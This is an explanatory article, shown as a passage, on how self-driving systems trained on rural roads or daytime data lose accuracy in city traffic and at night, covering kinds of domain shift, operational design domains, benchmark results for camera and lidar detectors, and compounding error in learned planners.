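# Self-driving systems trained on country roads and used in city traffic: how the mismatch causes failures, and which restrictions are reasonable

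## What a driving system learns from its roads, and what a domain is

A self-driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a car with little or no human help. Most now rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to many recorded examples instead of writing a rule for every situation. The model works best in conditions like those in the recordings.

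A driving system might be trained only on examples recorded on country roads by day, with open carriageway, hedges, tractors, fast oncoming cars and an occasional walker on the verge. A few hundred metres past a town sign, the car meets parked cars on both sides, a bus pulling out, traffic lights and forty people on foot. Nothing in the car has broken and its software has not changed, but its training examples do not cover what its cameras now record.

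Researchers call the conditions the training data came from (here, country roads by day) the source domain, and the conditions of actual use (here, city traffic) the target domain. A difference between them that can change how well the model performs is a domain shift, or domain mismatch. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to a basic assumption of machine learning that the training data and the data in use follow the same distribution. Real applications often violate this assumption, and performance then usually gets worse.

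### How the system is built and what training does

Engineers build driving systems in two main ways. A modular system has a perception stage that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, lanes and free space. Its planning stage then predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path and speed. An end-to-end system uses a single network to map sensor data directly to a path, or to steering and braking.

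Training is repeated correction. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a recorded image and puts out a guess, say a box with the label "car". A loss function expresses the gap between the guess and the right answer as a number, and the training program nudges every weight in the direction that makes the number smaller. Over many passes the program drives down the average over all *n* examples:

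average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a recorded input, yᵢ is the correct output for it, and f is the model. A situation that appears once in 100,000 examples barely affects this average. If a situation never appears, it has no effect, and the model's output for it is whatever results from weights fitted to other scenes.

For perception, the right answers usually come from people who mark up the recordings by hand, which is slow. *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving* (Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2022) reports that labelling SemanticKITTI, a widely used public set of lidar scans, took 1,700 hours. This is one reason developers do not record and label every kind of road. An end-to-end model can avoid most of this work by taking what a human driver did next as the right answer, but it then learns the habits that drivers have on the source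 roads along with their skill.

The system's design also affects where a mismatch can occur. In a modular system, each trained part has its own source domain, so a pedestrian detector trained on city footage may feed a planner that engineers tuned on country roads. An end-to-end model is usually trained on a single body of driving data, and a gap in that data can affect everything it does. Developers can also split the job by road type. Houben and colleagues describe using one model for urban scenes and another for highways, with a detector that triggers the switch between them when it finds unfamiliar input. Such a system can still use the wrong model if the detector doesn't recognise that the car has entered a city.

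### Country roads and city streets

Official statistics describe the difference between rural and urban roads mostly through crashes. Two American publications compare them for 2024, using the same federal register of fatal crashes. *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) comes from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) comes from IIHS, a research institute that car insurers fund. The pedestrian shares below are calculated from the IIHS counts.

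| Share of road deaths in each area, US, 2024 | Rural | Urban | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7% | 26% | IIHS |
| At intersections | 17% | 34% | IIHS |
| On roads with limits of 35 mph or less | 8% | 31% | IIHS |
| On roads with limits of 55 mph or more | 72% | 28% | IIHS |
| In crashes where a vehicle left its lane or the road | 63% | 36% | NHTSA |
| In the dark | 41% | 56% | NHTSA |

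Americans drive more than twice as many miles in urban areas as in rural ones, but the contrast remains after adjusting for mileage. According to NHTSA counts, urban areas have about 2.4 times as many pedestrian deaths per mile driven as rural areas, and about 1.9 times as many cyclist deaths. For all road users together, the death rate is higher in rural areas, at 1.56 per 100 million miles compared with 1.01 in urban ones. So country roads are not an easy version of city streets on which a system could learn the basics. Data from country roads includes many examples of holding a lane through a bend at 60 mph, where a mistake is often fatal, but very few that would help a model detect a child on a crowded pavement.

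European figures show a similar pattern. NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, reports from EU data for 2023 that vulnerable road users (pedestrians and people on bicycles, motorcycles and scooters) made up almost 70% of deaths in urban areas and almost 36% in rural ones. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* gives an urban share of 70% for 2024.

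All of these numbers count deaths, but what matters for a perception model is how often it encounters pedestrians. Deaths probably understate how much more often that happens on urban roads, because speed makes rural collisions deadlier. The British government's factsheet on pedestrians, *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), reports that 87% of pedestrian casualties in 2020–2024 occurred on urban roads, but only 66% of pedestrian deaths did, so a casualty on a rural road was roughly three times as likely to die. The companion factsheet on cyclists, which has the same main title, reports that 56% of cyclist deaths occurred on rural roads, which carry 31% of cycle traffic.

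Other differences hardly show up in crash tables. Sanchez and colleagues give the usual example of traffic lights, which belong to urban scenes and not to highways. A country junction is often a side road with a give-way line, while in a city the car may face several signal heads at once, only one of which governs its lane. Lane markings differ too. Many country roads have a centre line and a grass edge, or no paint at all, while a city street may have turn arrows, bus lanes, cycle lanes and stop lines, many of them covered by parked vans.

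Parked vehicles also hide people. British police recorded a view blocked by stationary or parked vehicles for 6% of the vehicles in fatal or serious pedestrian collisions, according to *Reported road casualties in Great Britain*. This figure is rough because it relies on an officer's quick judgement and covers only collisions for which the police noted at least one factor. People also don't keep to the places where a planner might predict them. In the United States, 73% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened away from intersections, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026).

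### Day and night

After dark a camera gathers less light, so its images become noisier or, with longer exposures, more blurred. Headlights show a person's legs before the face, oncoming headlights dazzle the sensor, and wet asphalt adds reflections. NHTSA found that 76% of American pedestrian deaths in 2024 occurred in the dark and 20% in daylight. Encounters with pedestrians may follow a different pattern. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* shows that the number of pedestrians killed or seriously injured on weekdays peaks between 3 and 6 p.m., when many people are out on foot.

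Night conditions also differ between the country and the city. According to NHTSA, 88% of rural traffic deaths in the dark happened where there was no street lighting, compared with 36% of urban ones. Night footage from country lanes mostly shows what the car's own headlights illuminate, so a system trained on it has had little exposure to street lamps, shop windows, brake lights and reflections in parked cars. "Includes night data" is therefore a weak description of a training set unless the developer also states where the footage was recorded and whether the roads were lit.

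The effect of darkness depends on the sensor. Lidar supplies its own light, and Sanchez and colleagues list resilience to changes in lighting among its advantages. They add that lidar models are still sensitive to changes of scene type, such as between urban and suburban, and in their tests the models lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. Lidar may therefore help a system trained in daylight to work at night, to some extent, but it does not prepare a system trained on country roads for city traffic.

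### Three kinds of shift

Nightfall and the town sign change different things, and statisticians have names for the differences. Write *x* for an input, such as a camera image, and *y* for the right answer to it, such as "pedestrian" or "brake". A domain is then a joint probability P(x, y), which says how often each input occurs together with each answer. It splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

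**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), the inputs, while P(y | x), the right answer for each input, stays the same. When night falls on a familiar road, for example, the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian doesn't. A model that had learned the true rule for every possible image would be unaffected, but real models learn it only for inputs like their training examples. Much of the mismatch engineers meet in practice is of this type. Houben and colleagues name changing weather and camera setups as causes of mismatch in driving, and Sanchez and colleagues distinguish sensor shift (another lidar, or the same one in another position) from appearance shift (other car sizes, bare trees, fog).

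**Label shift** is a change in P(y), the frequency of each answer, while P(x | y), the look of each kind of object, stays the same. In an invented example, a dim upright shape at the roadside is five times as likely to appear when a person stands there as when a post does. On country roads, one in 100 of these objects is a person, so the odds that the shape is a person are 5 to 99, and a well-fitted model gives a probability of about 5%. In town, 20 in 100 are people, so the odds rise to 5 to 4, or about 56%. In general, a model that still uses country frequencies will under-report people in town, even if city pedestrians look exactly like country ones.

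If an engineer knows how often each class appears in the city, they can correct for pure label shift by arithmetic, without new images. This doesn't work when a class is missing from the source domain. If nobody labelled a traffic light in the training data, the detector has no category for one, so there is no frequency to correct. Sanchez and colleagues use the term "scene shift" when different objects appear in different places.

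**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x) itself, so that the same scene requires a different response. New York State lets drivers turn right at a red light after a full stop unless a sign forbids it, but New York City forbids the turn unless a sign allows it. An end-to-end model trained on drivers upstate learns to stop, check and go, which is a violation in Manhattan. More upstate data would only reinforce the error. If the car's location is part of the input, the two red lights are no longer the same *x*, and the developer can supply city examples or a written rule.

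Label shift also changes P(y | x), as the roadside shape shows, so it is not completely separate from concept shift. In practice, a shift counts as label shift if the objects and their meaning stay the same and only their frequencies change. Definitions of "domain" also differ in how they treat labels. Houben and colleagues list one that consists only of the possible inputs and their probabilities, another that adds the rule for labelling them, and a third that uses a sample of labelled examples. Under the inputs-only definition, a change in traffic law with no visible trace would not be a change of domain.

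When a car drives from a country road into a town at dusk, all three kinds occur at once, and a single accuracy figure for the town will not separate their effects.

### Training data, declared domain and actual road

Makers usually describe a driving system by its operational design domain (ODD) rather than its training data. The ODD is the set of conditions in which they designed the system to operate, such as road types, geographic area, speed range, weather and time of day. Some laws and some software enforce these limits. The ODD is distinct from the source domain, which is the set of recordings used to train the model, and from the conditions the car actually meets on a given drive.

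A system's declared ODD can be broader than its training data. Suppose the maker of the country-road system declares an ODD of "paved roads with limits up to 60 mph, in dry weather". Every dry street in the town satisfies this, so the car can drive there within its declared limits even though its training data contains no relevant examples. The ODD can also be narrower than the training data, as when a cautious maker trains on both country and city footage but declares only country roads because it has not yet tested the system in town.

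If the same maker declares an ODD of "rural roads by day", the car can still end up outside it when a diversion sends it down the high street or the driver leaves the system on in town. The word "rural" can also cover streets that look urban. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* counts a road in England or Wales as urban only if it lies in an area of 10,000 people or more, so a small market town with a crossing, a school and cars parked on both sides can be "rural". In the United States, state highway departments base the distinction on adjusted census boundaries, according to NHTSA. Neither definition depends on what a camera would see, so a maker that uses one for its ODD has not excluded town-like streets.

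Actual road conditions can differ from the training data even when a car stays in the countryside. Houben and colleagues give a cycling race and a carnival as events that may deviate so far from the training data that the model predicts wrongly. On the day of a race, a familiar lane in daylight is still inside any reasonable ODD, but 150 cyclists fill it. The model may still assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, as neural networks often do on inputs unlike anything in training. Conversely, a quiet lane just beyond the permitted area may look like thousands of the training recordings, so that driving there breaches the ODD but involves hardly any domain shift.

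The level of automation, which the standards body SAE International grades from 0 to 5, determines who has to catch such a mismatch. Up to Level 2, the system counts as driver assistance, and a human must watch the road throughout and correct its errors, even when it steers and brakes by itself. From Level 3, it counts as automated driving, and nobody has to supervise it while it operates within its ODD. At Level 3 a human must still take over on request, while a Level 4 car must be able to stop safely if nobody does. Level 5 would have no ODD limits. Tesla sells its "Full Self-Driving" as a Level 2 system for all kinds of road, whereas Waymo's driverless taxis operate at Level 4 in set areas of particular cities. When the country-road system reaches a town, the last safeguard at Level 2 is a driver who may not have had to intervene for the past twenty miles, while at Level 4 it is the system's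 own ability to detect that it has left the countryside.

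## Detecting people, vehicles and lanes on unfamiliar roads and at night

On roads unlike those in its training data, a car's perception model can miss an object, get its position or size wrong, or report one that isn't there. The most common error depends on the sensor and on what has changed. In tests with fog, rain and darkness, a camera detector's errors were mostly missed objects. Lidar detectors in a new country mostly found the cars but got their size wrong.

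### How a detector loses an object

The first layers of a typical camera detector turn the image into features, which are numbers that summarise the edges, textures and surroundings of each patch. Later layers propose places where an object might be and produce a box and a set of scores for each place, with one score for every class the detector was trained to recognise and one for "background", which means nothing of interest. The software then discards every box whose score falls below a fixed confidence threshold and passes the rest to the planner.

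Unfamiliar surroundings can cause errors at the first stage of driving, when the system detects what is around it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced *BDD100K*, a large set of American dashcam videos, and used it to test a segmentation model (one that labels every pixel) trained on scenes from German cities. The model could not recognise American traffic signs and made mistakes even when labelling the sky.

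A detector has no class for some of the objects it encounters. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (Zhu, 2026) defines 14 categories for rural roads in China, including electric tricycles, low-speed vehicles and roadside stalls. A detector trained in cities may lack some of these classes, while one trained on country roads without trams has no class for a tram and can only label it as the nearest class it has or as "background".

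When the light or weather changes, camera detectors seem to fail mostly by mistaking objects for background. In *VFM4SDG*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied artificial weather and style changes of increasing strength to 2,000 test images and counted the errors of Co-DETR, a recent camera detector. Missed objects rose steadily and accounted for most of the loss in performance. Confusion between classes, such as calling a car a truck, stayed low, and false alarms stayed low or fell. In clear daylight, the detector's internal response to an object is concentrated on that object, but in fog, rain or darkness it spreads into the surroundings, and the object's score drops until the detector classifies it as background. The planner then receives no information about the detector's uncertainty.

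The layout of the scene also changes in the city. *HiLO* (2025), a study of how to merge detections from several sensors, compares highway and urban recordings. In the urban ones, other road users are spread more widely to the sides, parked cars line the road, and there are more pedestrians and bicycles. Every merging method scored lower on the urban recordings. This comparison does not isolate the effect of a training mismatch, because cities may be harder for any detector. But detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence, and training data that shows people standing alone on grass verges contains few examples of people half hidden between vans.

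A learned shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the source domain for accidental reasons. Sanchez and colleagues measured one in lidar segmentation, where a model assigns a class to each laser point. Lidar records how strongly each surface reflects the pulse. This reflectivity helps to tell materials apart, but it also depends on the sensor and even its firmware. The researchers trained six models on German data, with and without reflectivity, and tested them on German data and on recordings from a Chinese university campus. They scored the models by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the points labelled correctly for each class by all points that either the model or the annotators gave that class, then averages the results across classes. Without reflectivity, all six models scored lower on the German data and higher on the campus recordings. Three gained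 a point or less on the campus, but Cylinder3D rose from 33.8 to 41.9 there and fell from 66.9 to 60.7 on the German data. A developer who tests only on source roads would keep the shortcut, because it raises the score there.

In the last step, the system discards detections whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. Engineers choose this threshold to balance misses against false alarms, normally using data that resembles the training data. On country roads, most weak "pedestrian" scores come from posts and bushes, so a strict threshold misses few real people, but in a city the same threshold can miss many.

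### Country odds on a city street

With a fixed threshold, label shift (a change in how often each kind of object occurs) can remove a person from the planner's list altogether. Suppose the image evidence for an upright shape favours "pedestrian" by 50 to 1, ten times as strongly as in the earlier roadside example. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looks at the image:

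odds of a pedestrian = strength of the evidence × prior odds

Suppose that on country roads one such shape is a pedestrian for every 1,000 that are not. The odds become 50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05, or a probability of about 5%. In the city, where the prior odds are 1 to 20, they become 50 × 1/20 = 2.5, or a probability of about 71%. A model that has learned the country odds still outputs 5% in the city.

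With a threshold of 50%, the country model reports a pedestrian only if the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1, although 20 to 1 would be enough in the city. The evidence for the person in the example is 50 to 1, so the model doesn't report them. An engineer could correct this by multiplying the model's odds in town by 50, the ratio of the two priors, or by lowering the threshold there to about 2%. Either correction works only if the car detects that it is in town and the model's scores behave like true probabilities, which they often don't. The correction also can't restore evidence missing from the image. If darkness or a parked van reduces the evidence to 5 to 1, even the correct prior for the city gives a probability of only 20%.

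These odds are invented, but public datasets differ widely in how many people they contain. Yu and colleagues count 0.8 pedestrians per image in KITTI, which a German team recorded in and around Karlsruhe, 1.2 in their own data, and 7.0 in a pedestrian dataset from city streets. It is less clear how much such frequencies influence real driving detectors. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a detector trained on daytime data performs much worse at night, but states that it did not sufficiently explore label shift.

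### City and non-city images

Researchers count a detector's box as correct if its overlap with the true box reaches a set minimum. They measure overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover (intersection over union, or IoU). Average precision (AP) combines, over all confidence thresholds, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct and the share of real objects it finds. A perfect detector scores 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes. Studies require different amounts of overlap and use different images, so their scores cannot be compared with each other.

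The BDD100K dataset can be used to test directly how a detector trained on one kind of road performs on another. It contains 100,000 clips of 40 seconds from tens of thousands of American drivers, labeled by type of scene and time of day. Yu and colleagues trained the same detector, Faster R-CNN, on different sets of 30,000 images and tested each version on both kinds of road.

| Training images | AP on city images | AP on non-city images |
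|---|---|---|
| City | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Non-city | 24.9 | 24.3 |
| Random mix | 28.7 | 26.6 |

| Training images | AP on daytime images | AP on non-daytime images |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Non-daytime | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the gap between day and night is much bigger than the gap between city and non-city. This holds when the same detector is compared across test sets. The daytime detector scores 7.0 points lower on non-daytime images, while the city detector scores only 3.0 points lower outside the city. But these drops reflect both the mismatch in training and the difficulty of the new test images, and dark images are harder for every detector, including one trained on them.

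The test images are the same within each column, so differences in score come from training. On city images, training on non-city images lowers the score by 4.6 points, or about 16%, compared with training on city images. On non-daytime images, training on daytime images lowers it by only 1.7 points compared with training on non-daytime images. This suggests that a mismatch in road type lowered scores more than a mismatch in time of day.

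The city-trained detector did better even on non-city images, scoring 26.5 against 24.3 for the detector trained on non-city images. This is probably because city images contain more objects, so 30,000 of them supply more labelled examples. Part of the 4.6-point loss may therefore come from having fewer examples rather than different ones. A system trained on country roads would have the same handicap unless its developer collected far more driving data.

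The experiment is only loose evidence about country roads, because the "non-city" images in BDD100K include highways and residential areas. A residential street in California is more like a city street than a farm lane is, so the true drop in performance from training on country roads could well be larger. The experiment also used an old detector.

### Lidar and the size of cars

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied lidar detectors, which draw a three-dimensional box around each car. They trained the same detector separately on each of five public datasets and tested each version on all five. One dataset, KITTI, was recorded in a mid-sized German city and the surrounding countryside, always by day and in clear weather. Another, from Waymo, was recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On unobstructed cars within 30 metres in the Waymo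 data, the KITTI-trained detector had an average precision of 11.9, compared with 85.3 for the Waymo-trained one.

Despite this collapse in their scores, the foreign-trained detectors still found cars on KITTI. Most of the lost points came from boxes that were in roughly the right place but had the wrong dimensions. When the researchers relaxed the required overlap from 0.7 to below 0.4, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI itself.

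The cause was a difference in car size. The best-selling vehicle was a pickup truck about 5 metres long in the United States and a hatchback about 4 metres long in Germany. A lidar pulse reaches only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so the detector has to estimate where the far end is based on the cars it was trained on, which were German. The researchers tried several fixes, all on the same Waymo test.

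| Detector tested on Waymo data (unobstructed cars within 30 m) | AP |
|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI, no change | 11.9 |
| Average size difference added to every predicted box | 16.2 |
| Retrained on KITTI scenes with the cars resized to the American average | 53.3 |
| Retrained briefly on 10 labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| True dimensions given to every detected car | 77.1 |
| Trained on Waymo | 85.3 |

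Using the true dimensions is only a diagnostic, since a self-driving car doesn't know them, but it shows that size alone accounts for most of the performance gap. Adding the average difference to each box did little because the detector had already adjusted its boxes slightly, so the addition overshot. The ten labelled scenes gave the most encouraging result in the table, as they took almost no work to produce. However, the study covers only cars, and a planner that works from a box a metre too short would still miscalculate the available space.

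The closest published test of a country-trained system in a city was run in a simulator. Xu, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the City Teaches the Car*, trained a lidar detector in a virtual rural town, tested it in a virtual urban one, and compared it with a detector trained in the urban town.

| Training town | Cars (AP) | Pedestrians (AP) | Cyclists (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 82.3 | 79.3 | 68.5 |
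| Rural | 59.2 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Rural, then retrained with urban data | 81.9 | 79.9 | 76.1 |

Detection of cars again fell the most, by 23 points. Xu and colleagues had deliberately given the rural town larger vehicles and fewer pedestrians, so the size effect that Wang and colleagues found probably explains part of that loss. The sparse foot traffic in the rural data is a more plausible cause of the 13-point loss on pedestrians, which vehicle size can't directly explain. The urban detector could also have scored higher, because it learned from labels that roadside sensors generated automatically. With perfect labels from the simulator, the same detector reached between 91.8 and 96.6 on the three classes. The experiment isolates the change of town well, but Xu and colleagues chose how large that change would be, so the size of the loss does not carry over to real roads.

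Sanchez and colleagues trained six segmentation models on real lidar data from SemanticKITTI, the labelled version of the Karlsruhe scans. On scenes from the same dataset, the models scored between 58.3 and 62.3 mIoU. On another dataset with a comparable 64-beam lidar, they scored between 13.3 and 44.2, and Cylinder3D fell from second place to fifth. A developer choosing among these models by their SemanticKITTI scores would have had almost no information about which would perform well elsewhere.

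### Lanes and drivable space

The evidence for lanes is indirect, because Yu and colleagues labelled lane markings in all 100,000 of their images but did not test lane detectors across city and non-city scenes. A lane model has to tell apart the markings they labelled: kerbs, pedestrian crossings, and single and double lines in white, yellow or another colour, each solid or dashed and parallel to the lane or across it. A line across the lane may be a signal to slow down or stop. Training on roads with one centre line and a grass edge requires few of these distinctions, so a model trained there could mistake the stripes of a crossing for lane edges.

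Lane markings are also missing on many roads, both in town and in the country. The BDD100K annotators found few on residential streets and worked out the drivable area from the surroundings. A segmentation model trained on 70,000 BDD100K images learned to infer the drivable area in unmarked space too. It scored 79.4% IoU on the strip of road where the car had priority, but only 63.3% on neighbouring strips that the car could reach by changing lanes. The two kinds of strip look the same and can be told apart only by context. In a town, that context consists of parked cars, oncoming traffic and side streets, which are rarer in training data from country roads.

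The average score for lane markings rose from 45.4 with 10,000 training images to 54.4 with 20,000, but only to 54.5 with 70,000 images of the same kind. If a developer's recordings all come from country roads, adding more of them may therefore do little to improve lane detection in cities.

### Why night is hard for cameras

Each pixel in a camera counts photons, and the count varies randomly by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day has a random error of about 100, or 1%. If it collects 100 photons at night, the error is about 10, or 10%, which may be more than the difference in brightness between a dark coat and a dark hedge behind it. A longer exposure gathers more light, but a car at 50 km/h travels almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second, so nearby objects blur.

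Headlights help only at short range. When the distance to a pedestrian doubles, the headlight beam puts a quarter as much light on each patch of clothing, and the person's image covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera receives about a sixteenth of the light from that person. Oncoming headlights drive pixels to their maximum value, which leaves no contrast for detecting anything beside or behind the glare.

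Night also changes the content of a scene. *Similarity Min-Max* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that artificial lights make a night scene different in kind from a darkened day scene. The paper adds that software that brightens dark images does not necessarily help recognition, because its designers tuned it for human eyes. Brightening also amplifies noise as well as signal.

An increase in brightness alone can make a steering network fail. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) tested a network trained to steer around a track in a toy simulator. They added a constant to every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. With 80 added, the network could barely follow its reference, and with 120 added, it had stopped steering.

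Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Dark Model Adaptation*, made an early measurement on real streets. They tested a segmentation model trained on daytime images of German cities on 50 labelled night images from Swiss cities and suburbs. It scored 35.2 mIoU and, among other errors, mistook parts of the road for cars. They then retrained it in three steps on unlabelled images from early, middle and late twilight, using the model from each step to label images for the next. This raised the score to 41.6, compared with 39.1 for a single step over all the twilight images. The researchers describe the result as still a lot worse than daytime performance. The score excludes pixels in regions too dark for human annotators to identify.

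### Newer detectors and large pretrained models

Detectors have improved much since then, especially by day. Zhang and colleagues trained Co-DETR on 19,395 images from clear days and tested it in five conditions without further training. They also tested a version that uses DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images. The overall figures are mean average precision (mAP) across seven classes, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

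| Test condition | Co-DETR, all classes | Co-DETR, people | With DINOv3, all classes | With DINOv3, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 68.1 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 73.5 |
| Clear night | 50.4 | 61.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Fog by day | 43.4 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| Rain at dusk | 40.8 | 38.7 | 50.7 | 47.3 |
| Rain at night | 18.3 | 14.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |

On a clear night the standard detector lost about a quarter of its overall score and 11 points on people. On a rainy night it lost about four fifths of its score on people. Its score for motorcycles fell more steeply, from 58.0 by day to 25.1 on a clear night and 0.9 on a rainy one. As with the BDD100K rows, some of each drop reflects harder images, but how much is unclear because the study includes no detector trained at night for comparison.

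DINOv3 helped in every condition, and most on rainy nights. On clear nights it added 5.7 points overall but only 1.6 for people. Co-DETR's daytime gains carried over poorly to the worst conditions. It improved on an earlier method designed for this benchmark by 12 points on clear days, where that method scored 56.1, but by less than 2 points on rainy nights, where it scored 16.6.

The latest results are much better. *GIFT* (2026) reports 58.3 mAP in daytime fog and 49.9 on rainy nights for a detector trained on clear daytime images and tested in the same five conditions. Some of the improvement over the figures above may come from differences in model size and pretraining. Still, a score near 50 on rainy nights shows that the low scores in the table are specific to the detectors tested and are not the limit of what cameras can do in the dark. *GIFT* also reports that every model tested got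 worse on rainy nights.

Another approach is to use a large pretrained model directly. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, which finds objects from their names in text, scored 34.3 mAP on foggy city images without any adaptation. Combining it with a detector trained on clear city images gave better results throughout, up to 52.9 in one comparison, so general visual knowledge supplemented training on street images but did not replace it. *DINOv3* (2025) also reports a marked gain in robustness for a detector built on its model, but on a general image benchmark rather than driving scenes.

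If a developer starts from a network pretrained on huge numbers of photographs, many of them presumably taken in cities, a system "trained on country roads" has already had some exposure to buses and crowds, so country roads are not its only source domain. This exposure should reduce the shift in appearance. It does much less about object frequencies or confidence thresholds, which come from the later training on driving data.

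### What lidar, radar and thermal cameras repair

Sensors that do not depend on daylight remove part of the night problem. Lidar supplies its own light, but it does not register the colour of a traffic light or a brake light. It can detect painted lines only by their reflectivity, which transferred badly between sensors in the tests by Sanchez and colleagues. Distant objects also return few points. At 50 to 70 metres, the KITTI-trained detector of Wang and colleagues scored 27.1 AP on cars in the Waymo dataset, measured in bird's-eye view, compared with 63.5 for the Waymo-trained one. Airborne particles can interfere too. In half of the farm sequences in *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), a dataset that includes Canadian farm and forest roads, the recording vehicle followed another vehicle, and the dust it raised on dirt sections made detection harder.

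Radar sends out radio waves, so darkness doesn't affect it, and fog and rain affect it much less than they affect a camera. It also measures speed directly. But its picture is coarse, and a person reflects far less of the signal than a car, so the echo from someone standing beside a parked van can merge with the van's. City streets are full of such stationary objects. In the urban recordings of *HiLO*, the cars parked along the roadside were detected mainly by the camera.

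Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so a pedestrian stands out on a cold night even without street lighting. The contrast shrinks on warm evenings, when walls and asphalt approach skin temperature. Like lidar, thermal cameras cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Dai and Van Gool rejected them in 2018 as expensive and low in resolution, though this may no longer be true of newer hardware.

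Each of these sensors feeds a trained model that has its own source domain. Lidar models lost accuracy both when they went from German to American cars and when they went from the simulated rural town to the urban one.

### Gaps in the test data

Most public driving data comes from cities. *Panoptic-CUDAL* (2025), which presents lidar scans from rural Australia in the rain, describes urban scenes as well represented in existing datasets and remote ones as understudied. The rural part of *Boreas Road Trip* has examples of what is missing, including long stretches of dirt and gravel, hardly any buildings, speed limits up to 80 km/h, and vegetation and farm equipment that changed substantially within a month. None of the real-road experiments above trained a detector only on roads like these and then tested it in a city. The weather benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used also assumes that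 training and test images share the same classes, so it can't measure the loss in performance when a city contains types of objects that were absent from the training data.

Average precision also doesn't measure how often a car will crash. It gives a parked car across the street the same weight as a child stepping off the kerb ahead, unless the researchers score them separately. It covers the whole range of confidence thresholds, but a car runs at only one. It also scores each image separately, although a moving car records the same person dozens of times. A detector that misses each pedestrian in one frame out of ten can score about the same as one that misses the same pedestrian out of ten in every frame, but only the second makes the car drive towards a person whose presence is never reported to the planner.

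## Predicting others and choosing a path on unfamiliar roads

A car can detect everyone around it and still drive badly if it plans poorly. Both modular and end-to-end systems can learn much of their planning behaviour from recorded human driving, and recordings from country roads contain few of the situations in which city drivers give way, negotiate for space or wait for a signal.

### Why detection is not enough

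On a country lane, a walker on the verge nearly always keeps walking along it, so a model can predict well by extending each person's current movement. Someone standing at a city kerb has no movement to extend. They may be about to cross, waiting for a bus or looking at a phone. Clues such as which way the person is facing separate these cases, but they make little difference to the training loss on country roads.

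To pass a double-parked delivery van, a self-driving car has to recognise that the van is not queuing, then cross into the oncoming lane. In country recordings, drivers mostly either follow a vehicle ahead or overtake it at speed on a clear stretch. A model that has learned only these responses may wait behind the van indefinitely or pull out much too fast.

Where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, a self-driving car has to negotiate with the oncoming driver, whose behavior depends partly on what the car does. The driver may stop if the car edges forward, but will probably come through if it hesitates. A recording contains only one of these outcomes. Single-track country lanes with passing places involve a similar negotiation, but usually with one other driver and no cyclists in the gap.

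A self-driving system must decide how to respond to a traffic light as well as detect it. At 50 km/h, a car braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop. If the light turns amber when the car is 50 metres from the line, it should stop, but at 15 metres it should usually continue. A planner trained on roads without traffic lights has no examples of either choice.

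Even models trained on city data can fail to adjust their plans for a visible pedestrian. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released driving models on 246 Singapore scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. They erased the pedestrian from each image and compared the model's planned path with and without the person. The recording car was standing still in most scenes, so they repeated the test with the model's speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. Across all three speed settings, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of that person's later position in 787 of 4,428 cases. In only 15 of these (1.9%) did restoring the pedestrian both shift the plan by at least half a metre and increase its distance from the pedestrian by at least half a metre.

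Poor visibility does not explain this, since a separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image. Unfamiliarity does not explain it either, because the scenes resembled the training data of five of the six models. The test shows that a visible pedestrian can have almost no effect on a plan, but it does not measure how often a car would crash. It covers single plans of 2.5 seconds, mostly with an artificial speed, while a moving car replans continually and might still brake later.

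### How small errors grow

Many planners learn by imitation. The developer trains the model to reproduce what a human driver did in each recorded situation. The human keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly all the training images show the road from there. If the model steers slightly too far to the right and the car ends up 20 cm off centre, the next camera image differs a little from those in training. The next error is therefore likely to be larger, and it moves the car to a position that is even rarer in the training data. After a few seconds the car may be heading for the kerb, a situation that careful drivers hardly ever record.

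Researchers call this compounding error. The car itself causes the shift away from the training data, so it can happen even on the roads where the developer recorded that data.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the worst-case cost grows with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the model's chance of a mistake at each step, measured on situations from the human recordings, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the model never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at the first step costs up to T steps, one at the second step costs up to T − 1, and so on:

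expected mistakes ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

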